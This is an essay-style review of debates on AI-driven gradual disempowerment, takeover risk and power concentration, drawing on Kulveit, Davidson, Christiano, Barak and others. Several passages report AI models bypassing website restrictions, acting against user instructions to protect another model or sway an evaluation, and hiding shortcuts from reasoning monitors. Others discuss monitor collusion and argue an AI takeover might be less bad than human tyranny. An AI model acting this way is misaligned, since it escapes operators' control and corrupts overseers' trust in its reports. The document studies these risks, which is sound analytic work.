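If people keep control of AI, they might have plenty of time to deal with inequality. Davidson makes a version of this case in his notes. He thinks it may be too late to respond to an AI takeover or an AI-enabled coup by the time the danger is obvious, because powerful AI systems or people will be working hard to defeat any resistance. Gradual disempowerment would be slower, so people could watch it happen, understand it much better than they can now, and ask powerful AI for help. In the most extreme case, where everyone was losing control, everyone would have a strong motive to stop it. He concludes that work on the gradual problem can probably wait.

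Davidson would put alignment ahead of work on the slow process, but not ahead of preventing coups, which he considers as urgent as AI takeovers. He accepts that states will have less reason to serve their citizens once they don't need their labour, and that power could then pass to a fairly small number of officials, executives and owners of capital. But he doubts that those people would lose power too. He guesses that scenarios in which every human is disempowered despite aligned AI are about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

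The main weakness of waiting is that people would have less power to demand a remedy as the damage grew. Workers can threaten to strike today, when few of them have lost much to AI. Twenty years into full automation, the case for redistribution might be overwhelming, but the people making it could not press it by striking because the economy would no longer need their labour.

In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz argues that once people without capital have no leverage, any help they get is charity. He thinks an AGI economy would be so rich that a very small tax could keep everyone in great comfort. He expects that most small groups that ended up in control would share some of their wealth but keep their power.

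Putting off action until alignment is solved seems much safer for incomes than for political rights. Even selfish rulers might pay everyone a generous allowance, since it would cost them almost nothing, but they would have much more to lose by giving people the power to remove them.

Davidson suggests that a government could tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them to invest it and live on the returns. People would then have their own income and wouldn't need the state to approve a new payment every year. But a government is most likely to do this while it still needs its voters, so the proposal is a reason to act early.

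Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied to the notes that this sort of security still depends on the state. Property rights feel very stable to people in Britain or the United States, but they, like taxes, exist because the state enforces them. People would therefore depend more on the state after AGI. Davidson asked why they would depend on it more than they do now, when everything already depends on it. Another participant answered for Kulveit that someone who loses their savings today can still go to work, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension might starve, and that after AGI almost everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

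Kulveit has also complained about how people respond to these worries. If he says automation will weaken workers, they say the state will redistribute. If he says the state will have less reason to listen to its citizens, they say culture and democratic institutions will protect people, and when he questions that, they return to an economic or political solution. Each answer is reasonable by itself. But the economy, the state and culture all serve people partly because they need people, so all three protections could weaken at once for the same reason.

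Alignment researchers often tell Kulveit that aligned AI will solve such problems later, and that without it humanity is doomed anyway. Kulveit objects that this ignores whom the AI would be aligned to. The first superhuman systems will probably belong to a large company or a government, and by then weaker AI will already have changed what those institutions want and how much they need people. An AI that faithfully serves a ministry won't necessarily help citizens take power away from that ministry.

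Davidson expects leaders to have truthful AI advisers who could warn them before they made a terrible mistake. One commenter asked why leaders would listen, when they so often appoint bad advisers now. Good advice is also of limited use when the leader benefits from the problem. A president who benefits from the lack of free elections might not ask an aligned AI how to restore them, even if it could design an excellent plan.

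Kulveit concedes that gradual disempowerment matters most in worlds where people don't rapidly lose control first, which supports Davidson's ordering. The disagreement is over how long people can safely wait to address disempowerment, and where political power is at stake, they may not be able to wait until the problem is obvious. Deferral makes most sense for measures that a future democracy could easily adopt, such as a higher tax rate, and least sense for measures needed to preserve democracy.

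### How likely is catastrophic misalignment?

Christiano opened his Toronto lectures by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he meant AI systems would pursue their own goals and make the decisions that matter, and even a US president would be as helpless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US army. He thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible, but he hopes governments will slow it down and make the true figure lower.

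In an interview a few days later, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if developers don't slow down. He doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Part of the hope is that AI systems will work out a solution while they improve themselves.

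Field (2026) warns in *'Sock puppets'* that training rewards models for scoring well, which isn't the same as helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. A model that has learned to please its graders may behave well only while they can check its work.

Christiano has worked on this problem for longer than almost anyone and now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, so he is probably well informed. But his numbers are judgements, and there are no past takeovers to test them against. The specialists whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave much lower odds of catastrophe from misalignment, but they used a different definition of catastrophe and answered a year before Christiano spoke. He says the past three to six months have been extremely alarming for people who follow the field closely.

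His estimates of the probability of takeover also depend on how fast developers go, so that probability is partly up to company executives and governments. Someone might lower it by studying AI models or by changing what those executives are allowed to do.

Recent evidence from AI companies is less dramatic. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, often by working around a restriction. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects and were much less severe than incidents it disclosed in July and September. It nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

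These cases are weak evidence that Claude wants power, since an overeager employee might also ignore a rule to finish a job. They are better evidence that a leading AI company can't yet make its models reliably respect limits.

Google's finding concerns whether developers would notice something worse. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see whether the model is cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any production model, that put pressure on this written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model took somewhat more shortcuts by the end of the run but wrote about them much less, and the share it took without mentioning them roughly tripled, to more than a third. In a comparable run without the pressure, it kept mentioning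 shortcuts about as often as before.

This is a clear example of training that made a model look more honest while its behaviour got slightly worse. Taking a shortcut on a training exercise is far less serious than attempting a coup, but if the same thing happened with more dangerous behaviour, developers could be reassured when they should be worried.

Boaz Barak is more optimistic. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he agrees that current models can be dishonest, disobey instructions and cheat, but he thinks their misalignment is "bounded", meaning that a model's failures are related to the task it was given. The model might follow the letter of its instructions but not their intent, or break an obvious rule to finish the task. It doesn't generally pretend to do the task while secretly working towards a long-term goal of its own.

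If Barak is right, developers can use AI to monitor AI. A model that does a company's accounts and a model that checks them might both make mistakes, but they wouldn't collude. If each checker misses a serious problem 30% of the time, three checkers that fail independently would all miss it less than 3% of the time. In practice similar models probably share some blind spots, so the gain would be smaller but still worthwhile. If the checkers were secretly colluding with the model that does the accounts, adding more of them would achieve nothing.

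Much of what companies have published since Barak wrote in July fits his description. The October cases mostly look like models trying too hard to finish what they were doing. The more serious incidents happened during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic's September assessment of them found that the models kept trying to solve the exercise they had been given throughout, didn't coordinate with other AI systems and didn't try to hide the evidence. That is some comfort, although one model carried on even when researchers made it clearer that the harm might be real.

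However, in case studies from July, Anthropic described models that acted on a motivation of their own against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model or to influence an evaluation. This is closer to the behaviour that Barak thinks current models largely lack. The researchers were looking for clear examples of failure, so the cases show that models can act this way, but not how often they do in ordinary use.

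Barak does not precisely define bounded misalignment, and he accepts that scheming could emerge as models become more capable. He is somewhat reassured by how capable they already are. The OpenAI model that disproved the unit-distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, produced a 125-page summary of its reasoning, so it can carry out long plans. He also thinks that careful monitoring throughout training would probably reveal scheming when it first appeared, before models became good at hiding it. Google's result weakens this hope, at least where the monitoring relies on reading what models write.

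The larger uncertainty is what happens when AI systems build their own successors. Barak expects misalignment to grow or shrink from one version to the next, because it is unlikely to stay the same. Over ten versions, a 10% decrease each time would reduce it to about a third of its original level, while a 10% increase each time would make it about two and a half times as bad. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink with enough investment and good execution, without any new discovery. Christiano is much less confident that existing methods will work. Today's incidents can't settle this, because both accept that current models misbehave in mostly limited ways, and their disagreement is about much stronger models.

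Other work still has value even if Christiano's figure is right. If the chance of takeover is one in two, work on sharing power has half the value it would have without that risk.

His timetable may matter more than his percentage. If superintelligence arrives within a year or two, wages and tax revenues will barely have changed by the time people either keep control or lose it. Alignment and preventing coups would then be urgent, and a campaign to reform capital taxes would probably come too late to affect the outcome. If Barak is right and the danger can be managed over a longer period, automation will weaken workers for years while people are still in charge.

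Barak doesn't treat this as a reason to neglect alignment. He is particularly worried about concentrated power and thinks the best protection is to give courts, legislatures, journalists and ordinary citizens their own strong AI so they can monitor the government. They would need to be able to trust that AI. For example, a parliamentary committee couldn't rely on an AI to search ten million government documents if it might skip the difficult ones and report that it had read them all.

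## If AI did what its operators wanted, would most people still lose power?

An AI is aligned in the narrow sense if it does what its operators want, but most people would not operate the AI systems that affected them most. For example, someone appealing against a refused insurance claim might face an AI that does exactly what the insurer wants. Solving alignment would protect that person only if the AI also took account of their interests, or if the insurer still had some reason to.

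### Whom would the AI obey?

People who say "suppose we solve alignment" can mean very different things. An aligned model might serve whoever is using it, put its developer's rules above the user's requests, obey a government, or follow an institution's official aims even against the wishes of the person who currently runs it. The most ambitious version is AI that serves humanity as a whole.

| The AI is aligned to | Who gains power | The danger for everyone else |
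|---|---|---|
| Its user | People who can afford good AI | Rich users can run more and better AI than poor ones |
| Its developer | The company's leaders | They can limit or steer what every user does |
| A government | The officials who give the orders | They can suppress opposition without much human help |
| An institution | The institution, perhaps more than its leaders | It may pursue growth or security at people's expense |
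| Humanity | In principle, everybody | Whoever defines humanity's interests could do so to suit themselves |

An AI can be aligned to different people or rules, and these conflict in ordinary cases. Suppose a clerk uses a ministry's AI, built by a private company, to decide who gets housing benefit, and a minister orders it to reject claims from a city that votes for the opposition. The clerk, the company and the minister might all want different things, and the law might require something else. An engineer who has "solved alignment" still has to choose which of them the AI should follow.

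Reliably obedient AI would also remove a check on rulers. *AI-enabled coups* starts from the fact that even dictators need other people's help. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a dictator would no longer need that help if AI aligned with his commands could perform the key functions of the state. From his point of view, a soldier who won't fire on a crowd or a clerk who leaks a document is misaligned. Unreliable AI would preserve some of this check, because he couldn't be sure it would carry out his plan.

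Leaving AI unreliable would be a poor way to keep it from serving a dictator, since a model that disobeys at random might also disobey a hospital. It would be better to decide in advance which orders AI should refuse. For example, a developer could train a military model to reject unconstitutional orders. The model would then follow the developer's reading of the constitution rather than a general's, which is probably an improvement but gives the developer a good deal of power.

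### How everyone might lose influence

All of this assumes that some human benefits. In January 2025, Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans in general could lose influence even if each AI did what its designers intended. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the version published at a machine-learning conference, distinguishes two ways in which people keep large systems working for them. People exercise explicit control when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have implicit influence, because economies, states and cultures can't function without human participation. AI that replaces human work and thought weakens both.

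David Duvenaud, one of the co-authors and a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, explained the economic part of the argument in a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He accepts the economists' point that, in principle, there is always some wage at which a person is worth employing. But people are slow and unreliable compared with the machines he imagines, so employing them could be more trouble than their work is worth. Few businesses would want to hire 12-year-olds, even at a dollar an hour. He expects competition to push people out even in a society that loves them. Once machines perform surgery more safely than people do, a hospital that let a human surgeon operate would seem as irresponsible as one that let a visiting child try.

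People who lose their wages also lose some of their influence as customers, so companies have less reason to make what they want.

The cultural part is the most original and the hardest to test. Customs that harmed their followers used to have a limit, because a group with bad enough customs shrank or lost out to its neighbours. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as rejecting violence and sex. If machines make most of the culture and exchange ideas with each other, an idea could spread widely without benefiting its human followers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world use of AI assistants, suggests an intermediate stage in which people working with AI outcompete people working alone, even though what they produce with AI reflects human values less well.

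Duvenaud shares the view that governments treated people well because they needed them, and he adds a reason why governments might come to see citizens as a nuisance. If people's only income were a government payment, they could get richer only by campaigning for a bigger one, and many might become full-time activists. A government under this constant pressure would be tempted to reduce its citizens' influence, and might gain an advantage over rival states by doing so.

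Pressure in the economy, the state or culture can spread to the other two. Companies that profit from automation can lobby for laws that favour it. A government that depends on taxes from those companies is likely to listen, and voters may not object if AI-made news and entertainment present human decision-making as slow and dangerous. People may therefore be unable to rely on culture to restrain the economy, or on the state to restrain both, because all three could come to favour automation.

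Duvenaud thinks people will most likely lose their connection to the state slowly, perhaps until AI runs much of the military, and that someone or something will then take power quickly. Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%. "Doom" here covers the destruction of much of what humanity values, which is far broader than extinction, and there is no historical record to check such an estimate against.

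*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) reasonably objects that gradual scenarios like this one assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A country where a third of workers had just lost their jobs might ban some uses of AI or break up the companies that make it, and a war could destroy chip factories. But the scenario could still happen if people failed to regain their influence during these interruptions.

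### Davidson's critique

Tom Davidson gave the most detailed reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He thinks the convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment story either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among some humans. He therefore treats it as a useful way of looking at those two risks, not as an important third one.

He expects people to keep their capital, so the income that workers lost would go to other humans. A thousand families might own the whole economy, but all of its owners would still be human.

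Davidson thinks people's spending would largely shape culture. AI might make nearly all films, songs and news, but people would decide which to pay for. Some would fall for addictive or manipulative AI, but they would visibly do badly, and others would copy people who were doing well. Davidson admits this doesn't prove culture would stay healthy. The argument also depends on people being able to tell who is doing well, which is harder if the same AI shapes their idea of a good life.

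On the state, Davidson asks how the people at the top would ever lose power. He expects the most important players to be a few countries, mainly the United States and China, and a few AI companies, controlled by perhaps dozens of people. If they had solved alignment, truthful, superhuman AI advisers could warn them before they lost everything, and he can't see why they would still compete so fiercely that they lost it anyway. At worst, he suggests, they could stay in a bunker while their AI delegates fought, then take back control of the resources those delegates had won.

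Davidson also denies that handing decisions to AI is necessarily a loss. Humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and he compares insisting on human decisions with letting a ten-year-old make important ones. He is right that delegation differs from disempowerment. Someone who gives their tax return to a good accountant hasn't lost control of their money, provided they can still sack the accountant. Likewise, the danger with AI seems to lie in decisions that people can't take back.

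Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either of the other two catastrophes. If extreme power concentration had a 20% chance, everyone losing power would have a 2% chance, which is still a lot for something permanent. His guess also covers only the case where *everyone* loses power. He and Kulveit largely agree that *most* people could lose power even with aligned AI, but they disagree about what would happen to the few who still had it.

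### Would the owners stay in charge?

Kulveit replied that part of the disagreement comes from the word "aligned". He uses it to mean AI that does what its developer wants and approves, and that handles conflicts between the developer's wishes in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He expects gradual disempowerment even with such AI. If "aligned" meant doing what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, he would accept that the problem depends on misalignment. Davidson answered that even under Kulveit's definition, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

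Kulveit doubts that people with formal power will keep real control. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and its predecessors date back to about the 13th century. The king then had a lot of say over customs duties and could spend the money, but today he has almost no say. Shareholders in an AI-run economy might be in a similar position, with companies earning vast sums in their name but hardly consulting them.

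Kulveit also thinks Davidson is wrong to imagine dozens of people controlling states and large companies, because the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than it serves them. He expects an institution's AI to follow the institution's interests. If the US government's AI were loyal to the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist. If it were loyal to the state in general, officials might end up approving whatever it recommended. Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals.

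One commenter objected that kings didn't lose power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, James II lost his throne for defying Parliament, and later British kings gave up their remaining power after seeing what happened to Louis XVI. On this account, the history of monarchy looks more like a violent AI takeover, followed by surrender elsewhere, than like gradual disempowerment. The objection is strong for kings, but it is weaker evidence that shareholders would notice in time that they were losing power, since a king at least knows which powers he is supposed to have.

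Kulveit also argued that Davidson treats people's tastes as given, when culture largely forms them, so whoever makes the culture also shapes the demand for it. Kulveit's example is that anonymous Twitter accounts, run from India and Pakistan by people with very little money, influence what Elon Musk thinks, although he is more than ten million times richer. Davidson replied that humans would own the AI that makes the culture. Another commenter doubted that spending more would be enough to persuade people. The commenter argued that even if groups favouring AI rule paid for 99% of all content, the other 1% might be just as engaging, because a small budget could soon buy content about as entertaining as people can take in.

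Kulveit also cited an argument by the blogger Beren about what happens to owners who contribute only capital. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, so they were well placed to own the factories and railways too. But within one or two centuries they were minor figures in most industrial countries.

Beren thinks landowners lost out partly because the valuable kind of capital changed from land to factories, and partly because most of the growth came from new firms that outsiders couldn't easily buy into. Landowners also couldn't tell how much a factory on their land would earn, so they couldn't charge enough rent to capture the profit. Investors who bought into new firms knew much less about those firms than their managers did.

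Even small losses compound. If the original owners lose 1% of their share of the economy in each round of growth, they keep 37% of that share after a hundred rounds. If they lose half each time, which Beren thinks is closer to what happens in practice, they keep about 3% of it after five.

Ordinary investors already face some of these obstacles. During the exchange over Davidson's notes, another participant pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic has since gone public, but most people could not invest before it did.

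Yet the aristocrats lost their position to industrialists, who were also human and could own factories. AI systems would need a similar right to own property, or some way around the law, before wealth could pass from humans to them. Otherwise, the same process would replace one set of rich people with another. Aligned AI would also weaken Beren's point about managers, because an AI manager that faithfully served the shareholders wouldn't exploit their ignorance, though one that faithfully served the company might. His argument is therefore a much better reason to doubt that today's investors will keep their position than to expect humanity to lose its capital. Beren himself sees little direct economic incentive to build AI that works for itself, and thinks people could live far better than now while their share of the economy shrank.

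### Seeing the problem and failing to stop it

Davidson relies heavily on truthful advice, but good advice to each person doesn't always produce a good result for all of them. Suppose ten companies each have one owner, who can remove the last human checks on the company's AI. Doing so wins 5 units of business from the other nine companies but causes 1 unit of lasting damage to every owner, including the one who did it. Whatever the others do, each owner is 4 units better off removing the checks. If all ten do it, the gains in business cancel out and each owner ends up 10 units worse off.

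An honest AI adviser would explain all this and suggest an agreement to keep the checks. The agreement would work only if the owners could detect and punish cheating. Duvenaud compares the situation to the First World War, which many people saw coming and nobody managed to prevent. One of Duvenaud's co-authors, replying to Davidson, added that the owners might not agree on how to share the gains from cooperating. They might also be short-sighted and accept a deal in which they were rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI could do as it pleased afterwards.

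Davidson thinks a few leaders who deal with each other repeatedly, with AI to help them negotiate, could probably manage it. He also tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined a world with about 20 leading AI companies, several rival groups of countries, and hundreds of firms adapting models for sale. In this scenario, many customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger, so companies stop selling truthful models and may even deceive themselves. One country's AI can't verify that another's will keep a promise without inspecting its training data and code, which the other country won't allow. Davidson found the scenario more convincing than he had expected, including a version in which researchers had solved alignment. He still didn't think it was a very large threat, partly because AI companies would want truthful models for their own use.

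His two scenarios suggest a trade-off. Agreement is easiest when a handful of people control everything, but then everyone else has already lost power. Spreading control over AI among more companies and countries protects people from a small ruling group, but makes it harder for those companies and countries to agree to stop a race that none of them wants.

### Would a personal AI for everyone be enough?

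A society could give every citizen an AI that worked only for them, rather than trust leaders to use AI well. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed this in May 2025 in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, which he wrote in about an hour and a half. He thinks this would resolve most of the concern about people losing power, if each person's AI was aligned to them and competitive with other people's AI. Each AI could invest its user's savings as skilfully as a billionaire's AI would, and warn them when voters were about to lose control of a democracy.

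To make such representatives possible, Greenblatt suggests forcing AI companies to let other firms retrain their models. Those firms would then compete to offer the most faithful version, much as phone companies sell service over a network that another company owns. A shared safety layer would still have to block help with dangerous projects such as biological weapons. *The Intelligence Curse* also calls for AI aligned to individual users.

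Kulveit answered within days, in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, that companies and governments would have AI representatives too, and could spend far more on computing. Someone who sues a large company today faces better-paid lawyers, but those lawyers are still human, and an ordinary person sometimes outwits them. He would expect to lose if a cheap model represented him against the best model running at full power. Even if all the models were equally good, a company's thousand copies would have an advantage over the representatives of a thousand citizens who want different things, because the copies could share information and work towards one goal.

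In comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Greenblatt wondered whether Duvenaud and his coauthors doubted that everyone would get an aligned AI representative or doubted that having one would help enough. He suspected the latter. Duvenaud confirmed this, saying that even fully aligned representatives might not solve the important problems that need collective action. Mowshowitz calls gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome if developers align AI to particular users and nothing more dramatic goes wrong first.

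It is also doubtful that citizens would have access to AI as capable as the state's. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that a government would have little reason to let AI help people organise an effective protest against it. He thinks officials might have AI that does whatever they say, while everyone else gets "hobbled civilian versions". A commenter on Kulveit's post proposed that the state should instead give each citizen an equally powerful AI and let them all debate in a giant parliament. That would equalise computing power, but citizens would have to monitor the state using AI that the state controls.

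One commenter replied to Greenblatt by asking what the representative would actually do, which may be the hardest question. A cleaner replaced by robots could have the world's best negotiator and still have nothing to offer. Greenblatt claims that representatives would help people use the power they already have, so they would need to arrive while people still had some. But until AI is very capable, the results depend on the skill of the people using it, and large companies employ more skilled people. Another commenter thought this too gloomy because the powerful are not a single group. Some politicians and companies would want to protect the system of representatives from others trying to corrupt it.

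Kulveit agrees that AI representatives would help somewhat, and would much rather people had them than not, but he thinks people would also need a state designed to preserve their power. An AI that spots a fraudulent benefits decision is much more useful to someone who can challenge the decision in an independent court.

### Experiments on unequal AI

Kulveit wrote in June 2025 that his group had tried to study how AI systems of different ability bargain with each other, but had cut the work back to almost nothing for lack of money. Other researchers have since run similar experiments.

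The most vivid example is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them, and the models agreed deals without checking with them first. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs everyone had Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one run, in which everyone had Opus, led to real exchanges. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The average price was about $20. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 in one run, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another.

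People represented by the weaker model, Haiku, didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. Telling the AI to bargain aggressively made no clear difference either. If people don't notice when their representatives let them down, they are less likely to demand better ones.

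Other studies have found a smaller or less predictable gap. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) simulated consumer markets and found that buyers with weaker models paid roughly 2% more than buyers whose model matched the seller's. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested bargaining in supply chains. More capable models created more value for the two sides to share, but a model's maker predicted who got that value better than its capability did. A highly capable Qwen model, for example, was the weakest seller against other companies' models. A more capable model doesn't always get the better deal, so Kulveit's fear about cheap models is plausible but need not hold in every case.

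None of these experiments comes close to testing whether people would lose political power. Overpaying by $2 for a second-hand lamp is a small loss, and the buyer can always walk away. A gap in ability between agents is more worrying in dealings that people can't avoid. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses remedies such as providing everyone with a basic AI agent, or restricting agents to dealing with others of similar ability. That restriction might work well for second-hand sales, but citizens can't choose a tax office whose agent is no more capable than their own.

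Cheap agents could also spread power. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* suggests that they could greatly reduce online platforms' control over their users, and *Agentic Inequality* (2025) argues that they could let start-ups do work that used to need a large staff. Whether this happens depends on how many people can get agents, how good the agents are and how many each person can run.

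### When could people no longer take power back?

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis, points out that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Humans do have these powers under current law, and keeping them is an important difference from a takeover. But having these powers doesn't show how much influence people would have if AI did most of the work of government.

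In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for the American policy institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) model decisions in terms of coalitions. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how individual choices combine into collective ones. Their study responds to theories that a society can pass a threshold beyond which people no longer have the skills, institutions or political standing to take back control of decisions. They note that there is no widely accepted way to measure how close a society is to that threshold.

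A committee of five that decides by majority shows how such a threshold could work. With one AI member, any three of the four humans can outvote it. With two, the humans can outvote the AI members only if all three agree. With three, the two remaining humans cannot win even if they agree, so they can no longer vote to reverse the change, as they could after the first two additions.

Real committees may never give AI a formal vote. But if five human members always approved the AI's recommendation, they would have very little influence despite holding all the votes. A better measure of their influence than vote counts would be how often they overrule the AI, and whether officials carry out their decision when they do.

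## Is rule by a few people better or worse than rule by misaligned AI?

People who can no longer overrule their government have lost power, whether AI systems or a few humans with obedient AI run it. How much else they lose depends on what their rulers want and how long the rule lasts. In the earlier two-risk model, rule by a few destroys half as much of the future's value as an AI takeover, but that figure is an assumption.

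Roughly from worst to best, the main outcomes are:

- misaligned AI kills everyone
- misaligned AI takes control but lets people live
- a few people rule everyone else as tyrants
- everybody is rich, but a few owners make all the important decisions

This ranking can change. Life under a tyrant who tortured people might be worse than extinction, and an AI that happened to care about humans could rule them more kindly than many human rulers have.

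Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people alive and have about a 25% chance of causing extinction. The AI might kill people to make its victory easier or safer, or as a side effect, for example if its industry boiled the oceans.

But Greenblatt thinks sparing people would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. An AI that cared about people even slightly might therefore keep them alive, perhaps in shelters on a ruined planet. He puts the chance that the AI would care at least that much at about 85%. One reader put it at no more than 10–15%, partly because training that made AI care about people would probably have prevented the takeover. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is closer to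 Greenblatt's view. It argues that humans probably wouldn't want to wipe out a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, and that AI trained on human writing might have similar preferences about humans.

By this measure, human tyrants look much less dangerous. Half of humanity is about four billion people, and no ruler has killed close to that share. But past rulers needed people to work and fight for them. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) warns that an elite served by AI and robots might see no reason for the masses to exist. He considers this an unlikely extreme, but concludes that AI oligarchy and tyranny "may not be much better than AI Armageddon".

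### Who would actually seize power?

Tom Davidson goes further in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025), a rough research note in which he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

He first argues that the average person often falls short of their own moral standards, while current AI models are mostly patient, honest and kind. He thinks this difference comes from how each learned to behave. Evolution favoured selfishness in our ancestors whenever they could get away with it, and people still often benefit from it. Developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour, and they can monitor a model far more closely than a society can monitor its citizens.

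The average person wouldn't try to conquer the world, and presumably neither would the average AI. Davidson therefore compares the people who would seize power with the AI systems that would. Both look worse than average, and AI might look worse than people because its values are harder to predict. Most people want recognisably human things, such as friendship, love and games. AI's values might be better than these, or they might be bizarre.

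This could reverse the ranking, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose moral character follows a bell curve. People score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1, AI systems score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 3, and only those below −2 would seize power. The average AI is then better than the average person. But the average person who seizes power scores about −2.4, while the average AI that does so scores about −3.6, because AI scores vary much more.

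Davidson thinks this view exaggerates the danger from AI, because whether someone seizes power depends less on how good their aims are than on whether they respect the law and accept correction. An AI might want people to flourish and still take over because it expected to run things better. A takeover would prove that developers had failed to make the AI accept human control, but it would be only moderate evidence that its other values were bad.

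The example may also be too generous to people. They vary greatly, and anyone who seized control of the world would probably be unusually narcissistic, manipulative or callous. If human scores also had a standard deviation of 3, the average human who seized power would score about −3.8, slightly worse than the AI.

Davidson also fears human cruelty and incompetence. People sometimes hurt others for revenge or because they enjoy it, and AI seems less likely to hurt people for either reason. A human ruler might also make disastrous mistakes, such as mishandling a rival's threats, that an AI clever enough to take over would avoid. But Davidson acknowledges that a dictator whose position was secure would have less to gain from mistreating people, and could take advice from AI as competent as any that might have replaced him.

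Davidson's main doubt about his argument is that future AI may learn mostly from automated exercises, such as writing software, that reward success rather than kindness. AI trained this way might use much of the universe for something efficient but worthless. He still expects it to keep enough concern for people to create a good deal of value.

### Does good behaviour in training prove anything?

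Alignment researcher Evan Hubinger replied to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong that Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. He thought it might be easy if developers mostly trained models to imitate human writing, with a little feedback on their behaviour. But he expected developers to rely much more on rewarding results, which he thought makes a model's values harder to control.

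Another commenter argued that AI capable of taking over would behave well in training whatever its goals, because good behaviour is rewarded. Developers could therefore learn nothing about those goals from its kindness. One reply was that if a model is kind in every relevant situation, it makes no practical difference whether the kindness is an act. This is reasonable for a chatbot, but it doesn't help much in assessing the risk of a takeover, because a model that has only ever operated under human control may behave differently without it.

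This objection seriously weakens Davidson's argument from averages, since his evidence about AI comes from models that have no such power. It doesn't affect his point about human cruelty. Nobody can test how a person would behave with unlimited power either, but some people who had a great deal of power have used it cruelly.

Another commenter argued that hardly any competent person wants everyone dead, whereas many of the goals that AI might acquire by accident would lead to extinction. Someone else replied that no human has ever been powerful enough to do without other people. In this commenter's view, Hitler probably protected his inner circle because he needed its help, and he might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone with AI. The survivors would have had so little power that the commenter saw no great moral difference between that outcome and extinction.

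But most of what people want, beyond physical comfort, involves other people. A dictator who wants to be loved or feared needs people to love or fear him. AI companions might satisfy him instead, although there is no way to know. Survivors would also have some chance of a better future, however small.

A dictator might not spoil the whole future either. One commenter thought power-hungry people rarely care what happens in other galaxies, so most of the universe might turn out well even if life near the dictator was terrible. This would require the dictator to let others use those galaxies. Another commenter expected an ambitious ruler to send machines to collect energy from them so that he could live as long as possible.

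AI takeover looks clearly worse than rule by a few people for those alive today, because it is much more likely to kill most of them. The comparison is much closer for the long-run future, where it depends on the goals of an AI that nobody has built and on which people would rule instead.

Davidson's comparison also differs from the one that matters for alignment work, because solving alignment might lead to a working democracy instead of a dictatorship. One commenter therefore proposed comparing the average world where humans control AGI with the average world where AGI is in control. Another pointed out that extra effort matters most when alignment narrowly succeeds or fails. Almost-aligned AI would be more likely to keep some human values, so that failure might do less harm than an average AI takeover.

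### Would it be enough for everyone to be rich?

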